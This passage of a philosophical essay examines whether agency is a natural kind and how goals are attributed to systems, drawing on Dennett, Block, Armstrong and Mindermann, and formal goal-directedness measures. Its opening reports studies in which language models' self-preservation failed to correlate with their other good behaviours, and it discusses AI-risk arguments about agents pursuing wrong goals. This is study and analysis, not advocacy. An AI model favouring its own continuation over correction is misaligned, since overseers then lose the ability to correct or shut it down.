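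*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) scored 24 models on 37 behaviours, such as honesty and accepting correction. One factor accounted for 60.2 per cent of the variation, and self-preservation was again the exception, as the only behaviour that didn't load positively on it (−0.11). The study is mostly about good conduct, and Petrova and Burden note that the single factor could exist just because developers train for all the good behaviours together.

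Neither study tested whether models protect themselves over weeks of real work. Hunter and colleagues used another language model to grade short written answers, so a model could score high on power-seeking by using grand language. Still, the trait that alignment researchers most expect to accompany the others has repeatedly failed to do so.

### The argument over natural kinds

An essay on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with alignment researchers, argues that agency is not a natural kind. Its author worries that people who treat agents as a fundamental type of thing also assume that true agents maximize utility, which makes humans and animals look like failed attempts at agency.

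The author later explained that the idea came from Derek Parfit's work on personal identity. Parfit held that being the same person as a child in an old photograph consists only of facts such as how your memories and character connect to the child's. "Same person" is a convenient summary of those facts, and it can fail in strange cases. On this view, agency is also a summary of facts, in this case about how a system makes decisions and acts on them. It works well enough when we apply it to each other but could mislead us about AI.

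One commenter replied that the essay never says what a natural kind is. If it is just a category that is useful in science, as the philosopher W. V. Quine thought, agency qualifies as much as many other biological concepts do, and an argument that excludes it may exclude them too. The author answered that a natural kind should have a clear boundary, or consist in a clear property that things possess in varying degrees. This is close to the standard that gold meets, but Boyd's clusters don't have to meet it.

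Another commenter argued that evolution and reinforcement learning make agency a natural concept, especially for creatures that move, sense and handle things. The commenter agreed that these creatures are loose bundles of heuristics and nothing like ideal utility maximizers. The author accepted that some goal-directedness would probably emerge, but pointed out that evolution often produces results that are only "good enough".

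The reply from selection is the better of the two because it gives a mechanism, and the comparison with Parfit doesn't count much against it. Your memories, character and body normally stay together because one brain and one body carry them. In Parfit's strange cases, such as a machine that makes a copy of you, that arrangement breaks down. "Agent" may work for people and mice for a similar reason. If so, the question for a language model is whether anything in it keeps the features of an agent together.

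### Different mechanisms, different clusters

Perhaps a cause does hold some features together, but not the set we assumed. In the classic example, people used the word "jade" for a tough green stone that carvers prized, and it turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different chemical compositions. Someone who analysed a piece of one and applied the result to all jade would have been wrong about the other.

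The features of animals, firms and language models could cluster for causal reasons. Natural selection produces animals that mostly try to stay alive. Competition, law and investors shape firms, which make long plans and keep excellent records but sometimes agree to be wound up if their shareholders benefit. Hacking resisted extending natural kinds to human kinds, however, and firms are a human creation. Language models learn first from human writing, so their traits may go together because the same traits go together in the people and characters in that writing.

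Hunter and colleagues tested this last idea by predicting their results from known correlations between human traits. The predictions had a correlation of only 0.32 with the actual results, and some were the opposite of what happened. For example, training models to be cooperative made them more willing to help with harmful requests.

The side effects of training also depend on the method. When Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned a model on example answers, the side effects on other traits correlated at 0.71 with those of the same training on different models, but at only 0.42 with those of reinforcement learning on the same model. So two quite different models trained the same way can show more similar side effects than one model trained in two ways. If this holds for agentic traits in particular, a safety team could trust its predictions while the training method stays the same, but would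 have reason to be wary when it changes.

Someone who thinks agency is a single kind can reply that 0.42 is well above zero, and that the clusters should move closer together as systems become more capable, because planning and memory make each other more useful. Evolution offers a precedent, since octopuses and humans evolved camera-like eyes separately. Some theorems also show that a system must have certain internal structure to perform well. But the language model results can't show whether these effects are strong enough to make agency a single kind. That would require comparable tests on animals and firms, to see whether the same features predict each other in all three groups.

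## Goals as something attributed from a standpoint

A system has its features, and any mechanism that keeps them together, whether or not anyone is observing it. Daniel Dennett starts instead from the observer. His example in *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) is someone playing chess against a computer who wants to predict its next move.

### Opponent, designer and repairman

Someone playing chess against a computer can predict its moves in three ways, which Dennett calls stances. From the physical stance, you use the laws of physics to trace what happens inside the machine until it prints a move. This would work in principle but take far too long, though the physical stance is enough to predict that a computer won't reply if it isn't plugged in. From the design stance, you assume that the machine works as its makers intended and follow its program step by step. Dennett thought that the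 best chess programs of 1971 were already too complicated for even their own programmers to predict this way. From the intentional stance, you assume that the computer knows where the pieces are and wants checkmate, and you look for its best move. Most positions allow many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen reasonable ones, so the assumption helps even when it doesn't single out one move.

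The stances are compatible. The same person could take the intentional stance when playing against the computer, the design stance when improving its program and the physical stance when repairing it.

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, applies the intentional stance to a thermostat. If you assume it wants the room at 20 degrees and believes the room is colder, you will correctly predict that it turns on the boiler. An engineer doesn't need these assumptions because the mechanism is simple. Dennett still sees the difference between a thermostat and a person as a great many steps, with no sharp line. The same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if someone attached it to different equipment, so there is little reason to say its "belief" is about heat. If it could also see people shivering, shop around for boiler fuel and work out that a building in Winnipeg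 is probably cold in December, it would need a far more complicated mechanism and would suit hardly any other job, so saying it believes the room is cold would tell you much more.

Dennett attributes beliefs and desires only where doing so gives us predictive power we lacked before. Without this condition, his account would seem to apply to everything. A lectern, for example, behaves exactly as if it believed it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there, but we already knew it would stay put. Likewise, saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground adds nothing to our prediction that it will fall.

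### Patterns in dots and in people

Dennett denies that goals are merely a matter of the observer's opinion. Although an observer can choose whether to take the intentional stance, that choice doesn't determine whether the stance successfully predicts behavior.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) illustrates the point with a picture made of 10 rows of 90 dots, which form five black bars on a white background. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If nine dots are the wrong colour, you can send "five bars, except for these dots" in far fewer bits, because ten bits are enough to name any one dot. If a random quarter of the dots are wrong, a good code still needs only about 730 bits to record which ones. If a random half are wrong, the bars have vanished and this kind of description is no shorter than sending every dot. On Dennett's definition, data contain a real pattern if some description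 of them is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

Goals can shorten descriptions in the same way. Dennett's example is John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off and have eight neighbours. At every step, a cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on next, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell will be off. With roughly 10 trillion cells, someone could build a computer inside the grid that plays chess against itself. You could predict every cell perfectly by applying the rule to all of them for hundreds of thousands of steps, or you could work out White's best move in your head and predict the cells that represent it. The second method takes far less work, but it will sometimes fail because the program may play badly or stray debris may break the machine.

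Dennett thinks that people's beliefs and goals are as real as a pattern of bars visible in a noisy image. They aren't fictions, because people can use them to make successful predictions, which they can't do with astrology. He also thinks they can be real without resembling anything inside the head, because an orderly pattern can be the combined effect of many small causes, none of which looks like it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, by contrast, held that beliefs are real only if the brain contains corresponding structures, rather like stored sentences.

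Robert Nozick suggested a hard case for this view. He imagined Martians who know so much physics that they can predict everything we do from the movements of our particles. We would be to them what a thermostat is to an engineer, so perhaps we would have no beliefs or goals from their point of view. Dennett answers that the Martians could still miss a real pattern. When a stockbroker phones in an order for 500 General Motors shares, they can predict every movement of his fingers and every vibration of his vocal cords. But they miss the pattern if they don't see that many other movements, by him or by somebody else, would also have placed the order and had the same effect on the market.

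The pattern also lets people make some predictions with very little calculation. A woman answers the phone and says that her caller is coming home within the hour, is bringing the boss to dinner and should pick up some wine. Anyone who overhears her can predict that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle in it. This success would baffle the Martian, who can get the same result only by calculating, among countless other things, that the car will slow down at a junction five miles away and avoid a crash.

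A fair objection is that the Martians could also calculate what would have happened if the stockbroker had moved differently. Dennett (1994), in *Get Real*, more or less accepts this, granting that an unimaginably long list of physical conditions could match any prediction made from goals. The Martians would lack only the short description that explains why everything on the list leads to the same result. This makes goals objective in a modest sense, since whether the short description exists doesn't depend on what anyone thinks.

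Dennett's account doesn't define agency exactly, and he didn't want it to. He points out that an engineer can alter a good FM tuner until nobody can say whether it is a bad FM tuner or not one at all. He thinks that if we insisted on necessary and sufficient conditions for belief, no ordinary person would count as having any beliefs. He also never says how much attributing a goal must improve our predictions, or compared with what. Later researchers have tried to fill this gap with Bayesian statistics.

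### Four choices behind a verdict

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend the argument from goals to agency as a whole. They split Barandiaran and colleagues' definition of agency into four conditions and argue that each one depends on a choice somebody has to make first. They call the four choices together a reference frame.

An agent needs a boundary, and there is usually more than one place to draw it. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which may or may not count as part of the person, depending on the activity. Similarly, you can count a learning program's whole neural network as the agent, or only the last few layers, with the earlier ones as part of the environment. Quantities such as the best available policy can change with the boundary. Abel and colleagues don't base their case only on the choice of boundary,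 which you could see as merely choosing which object to ask about.

An agent must also be the source of its own actions. A bird flaps its own wings, but a wall hit by a wrecking ball moves with energy from the ball. For this requirement, Abel and colleagues rely on Kenton and colleagues' causal test, and the test's result depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If a model of the mouse on ice left out both how slippery the ice is and where the cheese usually is, the experimenter would have nothing to change, and the test couldn't identify the mouse as an agent.

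Goals are the most troublesome condition. It is a theorem that every deterministic behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. A rock fits the goal of rolling downhill, and also the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A reward function that is zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because no behaviour then gets more reward than another. An observer therefore needs a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful, such as simplicity or Dennett's test of usefulness.

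Whether a system adapts depends on what counts as a change. A thermostat turns the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. It adapts if any change of output in response to input counts, but not if its rule has to change, because it always does the same thing at the same temperature.

Abel and colleagues give no formal proof and no mathematical definition of a frame, and they leave open how to choose one. Their examples show that verdicts can vary with the frame, but they go too far when they call the choices arbitrary. The claim that a rock wants to convince us it is a rock fails for the same reason as the claim about the lectern, and that reason doesn't depend on anyone's taste.

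### Frames that don't convert

Something can be relative to a frame and still be exact, like the velocity of the passenger on the train. Velocity causes little trouble because two passengers with the same velocity relative to the carriage always have the same velocity relative to the track. If you know the train's velocity, you can convert one figure into the other without measuring the passengers again.

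A yes-or-no verdict on agency under one standard doesn't always determine the verdict under another. Suppose a thermostat and a mouse both meet the other three conditions for agency, so that only adaptation is in question. Both are agents if any change of output counts as adapting, but only the mouse is an agent if adapting requires a change of rule. Knowing that a system passes the loose standard therefore doesn't tell you whether it passes the strict one, and you would have to examine it again.

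Weaker rules do hold. For example, anything that adapts by the strict standard also adapts by the loose one, because a system that changes its own rule will respond differently to at least one input. Recording more than a yes or a no would also help, but a record detailed enough to determine the verdict in every frame might not be much shorter than a full description of the system.

The philosopher Donald Davidson thought that different interpretations of a person's beliefs and desires could be converted into one another, somewhat as 32 degrees Fahrenheit can be converted into 0 degrees Celsius. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett rejects the comparison because rival interpretations can lead to different predictions, while Fahrenheit and Celsius readings of the same temperature cannot. He imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who use rival interpretations to answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions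 about what Ella will do. They agree and are right 70 times, agree and are wrong 10 times, and disagree 20 times, with each right in half of the disagreements. Both are right 80 per cent of the time, but they attribute different beliefs and desires to Ella and dismiss different parts of her behaviour as noise. If neither can find a pattern in his mistakes that would improve his theory, Dennett thinks there may be no further fact about who is right.

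Dennett did think such ties were negligible in practice for humans. He borrowed an analogy from the computer scientist John McCarthy, who compared interpretation to codebreaking. The longer the coded message, the less likely that two unrelated solutions both make sense of it.

An exact definition of agency relative to a frame is therefore still possible, and it would settle every case once someone had specified the frame. But people would still have to argue about which frame to use, because the verdict can differ between frames. The verdict on a mouse or a stone would stay the same in almost any sensible frame. A language model, however, may fail the adaptation test on its own but pass if the boundary includes the process that trained it.

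### Is agency still a feature of the system?

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that frame-dependence makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. They look instead at how the system processes information. Class I systems react without memory, Class II systems have memory but follow a fixed rule, and Class III systems change their own rules as a result of what they have done. They claim that only Class III systems can be agents, but not that all of them are.

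The best reply is that these classes depend on a frame too. Kagan and colleagues put classical on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although engineers often use both names for the same kind of device. Suppose a thermostat switches the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. At 20 degrees, its action depends on whether the heating is already on. If we count the heating switch as part of the thermostat, the thermostat has a memory, but if we count the switch as external, its position is a second input alongside the temperature and the thermostat needs no memory.

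The line between Class II and Class III also depends on how the system is described. A neural network in training changes its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. If the weights are part of its rule, the rule changes and the network is in Class III. But you could count the weights as memory and the training algorithm as the rule, and then the rule never changes. There may be good reasons to prefer one description, such as the fact that weights change more slowly than the activity they control. Kagan and colleagues can still measure something objective, but they have to state which description they are using, just as a physicist measuring velocity has to state the frame of reference.

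### A machine that looks everything up

Kagan and colleagues also worry that behaviour can mislead us about what is going on inside. The philosopher Ned Block made the classic case for this worry in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, which describes a machine that can hold a sensible typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers first list every possible typed conversation of that length in which one side always replies sensibly. When you type a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After you reply, it searches again using the whole conversation so far. The machine would reply sensibly to anything, but Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers did all the thinking.

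Nobody could build Block's machine. Block considers an estimate that there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful 20-word sentences. At 100 sentences an hour, that gives 10<sup>1500</sup> possible hour-long conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against a claim about what intelligence is.

Block was writing about intelligence, but the same problem arises for goals, and chess provides a real example. Programmers have worked out the result of every position with up to seven pieces, so a computer can play these endings perfectly by looking up its moves. The intentional stance works very well on such a computer. If you assume it wants to win, you can predict that it won't throw away a winning position, although it does no planning.

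In *Get Real*, Dennett answers that looking things up is not a sign of mindlessness. Navigators find their position from tables because someone did the difficult trigonometry in advance. If Oscar Wilde had lain awake every night preparing replies to remarks someone might make, the jokes would still have been his. A giant table of clever answers is therefore evidence of an intelligent agent at work, even if we can't tell from the machine who or where that agent is. Dennett also has no interest in definitions that hold in every logically possible world. Physicists don't worry about what to call something that attracts iron but lacks the internal structure of a magnet. If they found one, the problem for their theory would matter much more than the name.

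This is a good answer for a working scientist, but giving it means conceding to Block that behaviour alone doesn't tell you where the thinking happened. To find that out, you have to know how the machine produces its replies. For the chess table, the answer depends partly on where you draw the system's boundary. If stalemate became a win, the table would go on giving the old moves, while its programmers would calculate a new table. So the table passes the adaptation test only if its programmers count as part of the system. Anyone who wants a definition that settles every system has to decide cases like this, which Dennett declines to do.

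### Why the next prediction should come true

Rohin Shah raises a problem with applying Dennett's intentional stance to AI risk in a comment on *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021), an essay that recommends the stance to alignment researchers. People who think AI could cause human extinction usually say that a system will do something new and disastrous after its release because it is an agent with the wrong goal. If "agent" only means that the intentional stance predicts the system well, calling it an agent explains very little. The stance has worked so far in situations where nothing of the kind happened, and Shah asks why it should keep working in one where it predicts extinction. He thinks the argument needs something else, such as details of the system's inner workings, trends across many systems, or evidence about what sort of solutions training tends to produce.

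In reply, jbkjr suggests a stricter version of the stance, in which a model of a system's goals must predict its behaviour in new situations as well as familiar ones. Building such a model would require assumptions about the system's mechanism. These would explain why the system is predictable, but the stance would still explain what "agent" means. Shah agrees with this reply.

Their agreement is sensible, but we still have to study mechanisms to answer most questions. For example, we can't use the intentional stance to predict what a mouse that has only ever seen yellow cheese will do when the cheese is white and something else is yellow.

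In *True Believers*, Dennett gives an easy answer to why the intentional stance works and distinguishes it from a hard one. The easy answer is that engineers designed thermostats well and evolution designed people well. The hard answer would explain how the machinery produces the behaviour, and he wrote that nobody knew this for people. For a neural network, the easy answer is that training favoured behaviour that fits the goal. This gives us some reason to trust the stance in situations like those in training, but much less in the unfamiliar ones Shah asks about.

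## Why every behaviour can be described as pursuing some goal

Abel and colleagues relied on a theorem that every deterministic behaviour fits some goal. The proof takes only a few lines.

A policy is deterministic if it gives exactly one action for each history of inputs. Take any such policy and define a utility function that pays 1 at each step for the action the policy gives, and 0 for any other action. A system that follows the policy for 10 steps earns 10, which is the maximum. A system that departs from it once earns 9 at most. The policy is therefore optimal for this utility function, and no other policy does as well, provided that every sequence of inputs has some chance of occurring. (A departure in a situation that never arises would cost nothing.)

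A thermostat whose switch is stuck keeps the heating on all the time. Its behaviour can be described as pursuing a goal that gives one point for heating at each temperature reading, whatever the temperature. If the room is at 17, then 21, then 25 degrees, the stuck thermostat scores 3, while a working thermostat set to 20 degrees heats only at the first reading and scores 1. Judged by this goal, the stuck thermostat is a perfect agent and outperforms the working one.

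The construction needs a small change if actions can affect how long the system runs. Suppose that three steps of continuous heating blow a fuse, but switching off once would keep the thermostat running for ten steps. With a reward of 1 for each step that matches its actual behaviour, the thermostat would get 3 for heating continuously and 9 for switching off once, so its actual behaviour would not maximize the reward. Giving no reward from the first departure onwards fixes this.

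The function built to fit the behaviour predicts it perfectly, but you can only write that function down if you already know the behaviour. The reward of zero for everything, which Abel and colleagues also mention, fits any behaviour, even random behaviour, so it predicts nothing.

In a discussion of AI risk, Rohin Shah argued that maximizing some utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed, because any behaviour maximizes some utility function and not all behaviour is goal-directed. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarizes this argument and accepts it as technically sound. According to coherence theorems, consistent choosers act as if they maximize a utility function, but we can't infer anything about goals from these theorems without some further assumption.

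The fact that every behaviour can be described as pursuing some goal does not rule out an exact definition of agency. The definition "a system is an agent if its behaviour is optimal for some utility function" is exact, but every system meets it.

### A world that punishes every other move

The thermostat's tailored goal refers directly to its own actions, which looks like cheating. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) get a similar result without putting the actions into the goal. They describe a system as a transducer, an object that gives probabilities for its next output and becomes another transducer after each output and input. A mouse that has just smelled cheese on the left is a different transducer from the mouse a moment earlier. The description covers only the system's outward behaviour.

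The environment is a second transducer that takes in the system's actions and gives out sensor readings, along with a success signal, which the system can't see. A system is optimal if it maximizes the probability that success occurs at least once. The environment is part of the observer's interpretation. It represents what the system supposedly believes and wants, so it doesn't have to resemble the real world. A mouse that runs left in an empty maze could be optimal for an imaginary maze with cheese on the left.

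The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), proves that a behaviour is uniquely optimal for some such environment if and only if it is deterministic. For any deterministic policy, one such environment sends random sensor readings and gives a 3/4 chance of success at every step. The first time the system departs from the policy, this environment turns into one that McGregor and colleagues call "doom", where success never occurs. A system that always follows the policy is certain to succeed eventually. One that strays at the third step gets only three chances, so it fails with probability 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/64. On this interpretation, the stuck thermostat believes that if it switched off the heating, it could never succeed afterwards.

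Random behaviour can't be uniquely optimal, because it is a mixture of other policies and its chance of success is an average of theirs. At least one of those policies must do as well as the average. For example, a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time can't do better than both of the policies it mixes. So if we required an agent to have a goal for which its behaviour is uniquely optimal, the stuck thermostat would count as an agent but the mouse wouldn't.

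McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". The systems whose behaviour a goal and beliefs can uniquely specify have nothing special in common except that they are deterministic. This undermines the expectation that agents behave in some distinctive way, which would let you test for agency by watching what a system does. The companion paper says this calls into question whether you can, in principle, tell agents from non-agents by asking which task a behaviour is optimal for.

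That conclusion is too broad if it covers every behavioural test. The theorem rules out tests based on whether any goal fits the behaviour, but not tests based on how good the best explanation is. McGregor and colleagues more or less concede this. They say their framework lacks a crucial part of Dennett's idea, that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others. They also say it can't yet be used to tell which attributions are better. They doubt that it would ever be fruitful to explain a real agent's behaviour by its belief that it must act exactly as it does. They suspect the answer lies in limits on a system's resources.

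Another way to narrow the possible interpretations of a machine is to examine its internal states. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, match each internal state to a belief about hidden features of the world. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of acting on incomplete information.) When an input changes the machine's state, the matching belief has to change as Bayes' theorem requires, and the machine has to act optimally given its beliefs. These requirements exclude some interpretations that behaviour alone would allow, but the beliefs only need to be consistent with one another, not true. Biehl and Virgo also acknowledge how much the observer decides in advance. They choose a particular model of a machine, treat beliefs as exact probabilities and goals as expected reward, and suspect that other choices would lead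 to other notions of an agent.

### Alice calls

So far every system has pursued its supposed goal perfectly. People make mistakes, which makes their goals harder to identify, because any behaviour could be a good attempt at one goal or a bad attempt at another. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) splits a person into a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into a policy and contains all the person's skill and bias. The paper shows that any reward function fits any policy if you choose the right planner. For example, the planner could ignore the reward function and always produce that policy.

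This sounds like a job for Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward function. Three silly explanations turn out to be among the shortest:

- a planner that produces the policy regardless, with a reward of 0 for everything
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does
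- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person actually does

Suppose that the shortest program for someone's behaviour takes a million bits. A planner and a reward function together determine the behaviour, so no pair can be much shorter than that. Each silly pair consists of that program plus a few lines of code. A sensible pair has to include more information, such as where the person goes wrong and by how much. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that details like these make sensible pairs longer than silly ones, though they offer this as a conjecture.

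Preferring the simplest explanation also doesn't distinguish a goal from its exact opposite. If you reverse both the reward function and the planner in any explanation, the new explanation predicts the same behaviour and is only a few bits longer. For example, the moves of a chess player who wants to win and plays well can also be explained as those of a player who wants to lose and is very bad at losing.

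The result depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the correct explanation of human behaviour is written as the single character 0, so Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their claim to languages that express a few basic operations briefly. Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. Counting running time as well as length still ranks the silly explanations near the top. If only the reward function has to be simple, the explanation with a reward of 0 ranks first, and if only the planner has to be simple, the other two silly explanations do.

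Their poker example shows how two opposite readings of the same behaviour can both look reasonable. Alice holds two kings, and the shared cards include a third king and two tens, which gives her a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which is just one of the 990 pairs he could have, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win a large pot, having concluded from his manner that he has the tens. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, but calling is rational under either one.

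In ordinary life we would watch her play again, preferably with Bob's cards face up. If she still called when she could see she would win, we would conclude she wanted the money. But someone could insist she wants Bob and misreads cards in just that situation. We dismiss this because we assume people can usually see what is in front of them. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and argue that people must share them because observation alone can't supply them.

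Testing Alice's eyesight would work only if she tried to do well, because someone who wants to fail an eye test can do so. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes similar research, in which people perform tasks with known rewards and researchers use the results to estimate how rational they are. This is sensible, but it also assumes that the participants adopt the goal they are given. Reading Alice's mind would be better, if we could find out whether her decision used the cards or Bob's behaviour, but we would then need to know which parts of her brain represent the cards.

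Some ambiguity about a system's goal remains even if we know it plans well. Suppose a mouse values each step's reward at 0.9 times the previous step's. Add a payment of 0.9 for entering a certain room, a charge of 0.1 for each step it stays and a charge of 1 for leaving. These cancel exactly after discounting, so they never change what the mouse should do. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that even when the environment and discount rate are known, rewards for actions in particular situations can be recovered only up to adjustments of this kind, however much behaviour we observe. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers the case where they are unknown, in which choices alone don't determine rewards, beliefs and discounting together.

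### Four restrictions and their costs

If every behaviour can be described as pursuing some goal, "has a goal" is only informative when some goals are ruled out. One option is to penalise complex goals. A complete table of a chess program's moves would be enormous, while "checkmate" and a search procedure can be described briefly. The penalty has to compare the length of the goal with the length of the behaviour, because a stuck thermostat can also be given a very short goal, and total indifference is even shorter. This approach requires a language in which to measure length and, given Armstrong and Mindermann's result, some standard for how well the system pursues its goals.

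Another restriction is to exclude the system's own actions from the goal and allow only states of the world, such as the temperature of the room. A heater that switches on and off by the clock is then not uniquely optimal for any fixed goal about temperature, because at 20 degrees it sometimes heats and sometimes doesn't, so both would have to be equally good. For systems that plan well, the restriction can also remove most of the ambiguity about rewards. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* shows that rewards that depend only on states can be recovered up to a constant if the environment meets a certain condition. But the restriction assumes that actions can be clearly separated from states of the world, which is difficult if a thermostat keeps a log of its own switching, because the log is a state of the world that records its actions. It also excludes some real goals, such as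 a dancer's goal of performing the steps.

McGregor and colleagues favour limiting the system's resources, which can change which policy is optimal. In their example, a driver wants the second exit on a motorway where all the exits look alike, and he can't remember whether he has passed any. If he always turns off, he takes the first exit, and if he never does, he drives for ever. His best policy is to toss a coin at each exit, which succeeds with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. A random policy is therefore uniquely optimal among drivers with no memory, although no random policy is uniquely optimal without such a limit. If he could remember passing one exit, he could take the second every time, and tossing a coin would be a mistake. Anyone who applies this restriction has to specify what else the system could have done. If the limits are so tight that only the stuck thermostat's policy is left,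 that policy is optimal again.

Finally, we can require the goal to predict behaviour under changed conditions. A goal built to fit a record of past actions rewards those actions but doesn't predict what the system will do in new situations. This seems to me the most useful restriction for safety, but we can apply it only if we know what the system believes about the new conditions.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that a system's goal and past behaviour may not be enough to predict what it will do in new conditions, even if it is optimal and has learned the exact effects of its actions in familiar ones. In the paper's example, a medical AI prefers the second of two treatments because it works for 60 per cent of patients, while the first works for 40 per cent. Some patients then also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two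 sets of beliefs the AI might hold about these patients fit everything observed so far. Under one, the success rates become 20 and 80 per cent, so the AI should stay with the second treatment. Under the other, they become 80 and 40 per cent, so it should switch. Its goal and past behaviour are the same in both cases, so observers can't use them to predict which treatment it will choose. The paper also proves that observers can sometimes rule out particular actions, and that this is easier when the new condition was already common in the data.

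### Who chooses the restriction?

Someone has to choose among these restrictions and fill in their details, so whether a system counts as goal-directed again depends on the observer's judgement. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts this, replying to Shah that if modelling a system as a maximizer is a good idea for you, the system's behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to you.

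Some of the choices leave less room for judgement than others. Once you have decided where the system ends, how much memory a chip has is a matter of fact. A hospital that wants to know how an AI will treat patients on a second drug has a good reason to test that condition rather than another. You can't determine by measurement which language is right for measuring simplicity, but switching between ordinary programming languages changes the length of a description by a roughly fixed amount. That amount hardly matters when you compare "checkmate" with a table of a billion moves, but it can change which explanation is shorter when the two differ by a few lines, as a goal and its opposite do.

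The restrictions can also give different results for the same system. The stuck thermostat counts as pursuing a goal if goals only have to be about the world, because constant heating is the best way to make a room as hot as possible. It doesn't count if the goal has to be shorter than a description of the behaviour, since no goal is shorter to state than "always on". It also doesn't count if it has to keep pursuing the goal when conditions change, because if you replace the heater with a cooler, it will run the cooler all day.

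## Formal measures of goal-directedness and where they disagree

Three formal definitions are meant to improve on "has a goal", and each relies mainly on a different restriction. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) penalises complicated explanations. Kenton and colleagues consider what a system would do under changed conditions. MacDermott and colleagues usually exclude a system's own actions from its goal. The definitions lead to different results even for a stone and a thermostat.

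### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turn Dennett's comparison of stances into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that gives its action for each input, and an agent by a goal and a rate of mistakes. An observer doesn't know in advance which rule or goal to try. They therefore average the predictions of many rules, weighted by how plausible each one is beforehand, and do the same for many goals. They call each average a mixture. If "agent" and "device" start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

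probability that the system is an agent = A / (A + D)

where A is the probability that the agent mixture gives to everything the system did, and D is the probability that the device mixture gives to it.

A mouse sees cheese on the left or right and always goes towards it. The device mixture treats the two situations separately, and in each it gives the mouse's first move a probability of 1/2, then 2/3 if the mouse does the same again, then 3/4, and so on. Five trials with the cheese on each side therefore get a probability of 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36. If cheese is the only goal on the list, the agent mixture has one unknown, how reliably the mouse pursues cheese, so it gives the same ten trials a probability of 1/11. The probability that the mouse is an agent is then 36/47, or 77 per cent. After only one trial it is 50 per cent, because both mixtures gave the move a probability of 1/2.

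The experiments use a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's rule can depend on what is in front of the triangle and on the triangle's last move, so there are 24 possible situations and about 10<sup>14</sup> possible rules. An agent's goal is to reach one of the balloons. The scores below are minus the natural logarithm of A or D, so lower is better.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
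|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Headed for magenta, then went to green | 64.5 | 30.3 or 92.1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

Most of these results are sensible, but the one for the blue balloon looks odd at first. The odds that the dawdling triangle is an agent are nearly 100,000 to one, compared with about 940 to one for the triangle that went straight to its target. The blue balloon was hard to reach, so reaching it at all was strong evidence of agency. The calculation measures how confident we should be that a system is an agent, not how strongly it pursues its goal.

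The triangle that changed direction has two agent scores, which come from different assumptions about agents. If an agent must keep one goal throughout, the score is 92.1, and the odds are about a trillion to one that the triangle is a device. If an agent can switch goals, with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t, the score falls to 30.3, and the odds favor an agent even more strongly. Allowing switches is reasonable because people often change their minds halfway. But both calculations use the same movements, and an observer who did only one of them would be almost certain of its result.

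The result also depends on which goals are listed. Orseau and colleagues admit that it is tempting to say the wall-following triangle wants to avoid walls, but that was not one of the four goals. Guessing evenly among the four moves would have scored 100 × ln 4 = 138.6 for the random triangle, which is better than both mixtures. The method still gives a 92 per cent probability that this triangle is a device, because the only options are device and agent.

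A more general version would include every rule and every goal that a computer program can express, and halve the weight of each for every extra bit in its program. But one of the possible programs works out the best actions for any goal it is given, so any agent can be rewritten as a device by adding a fixed number of bits. However long you watch, the evidence can never favour the agent explanation by more than that number of bits. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run. Devices are then penalised for the time they spend planning while agents are not, and everything may look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest something like doubling the penalty on the length of the goal. They don't derive the factor of two, and a different factor would move the boundary between agents and devices.

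### Changing what actions do

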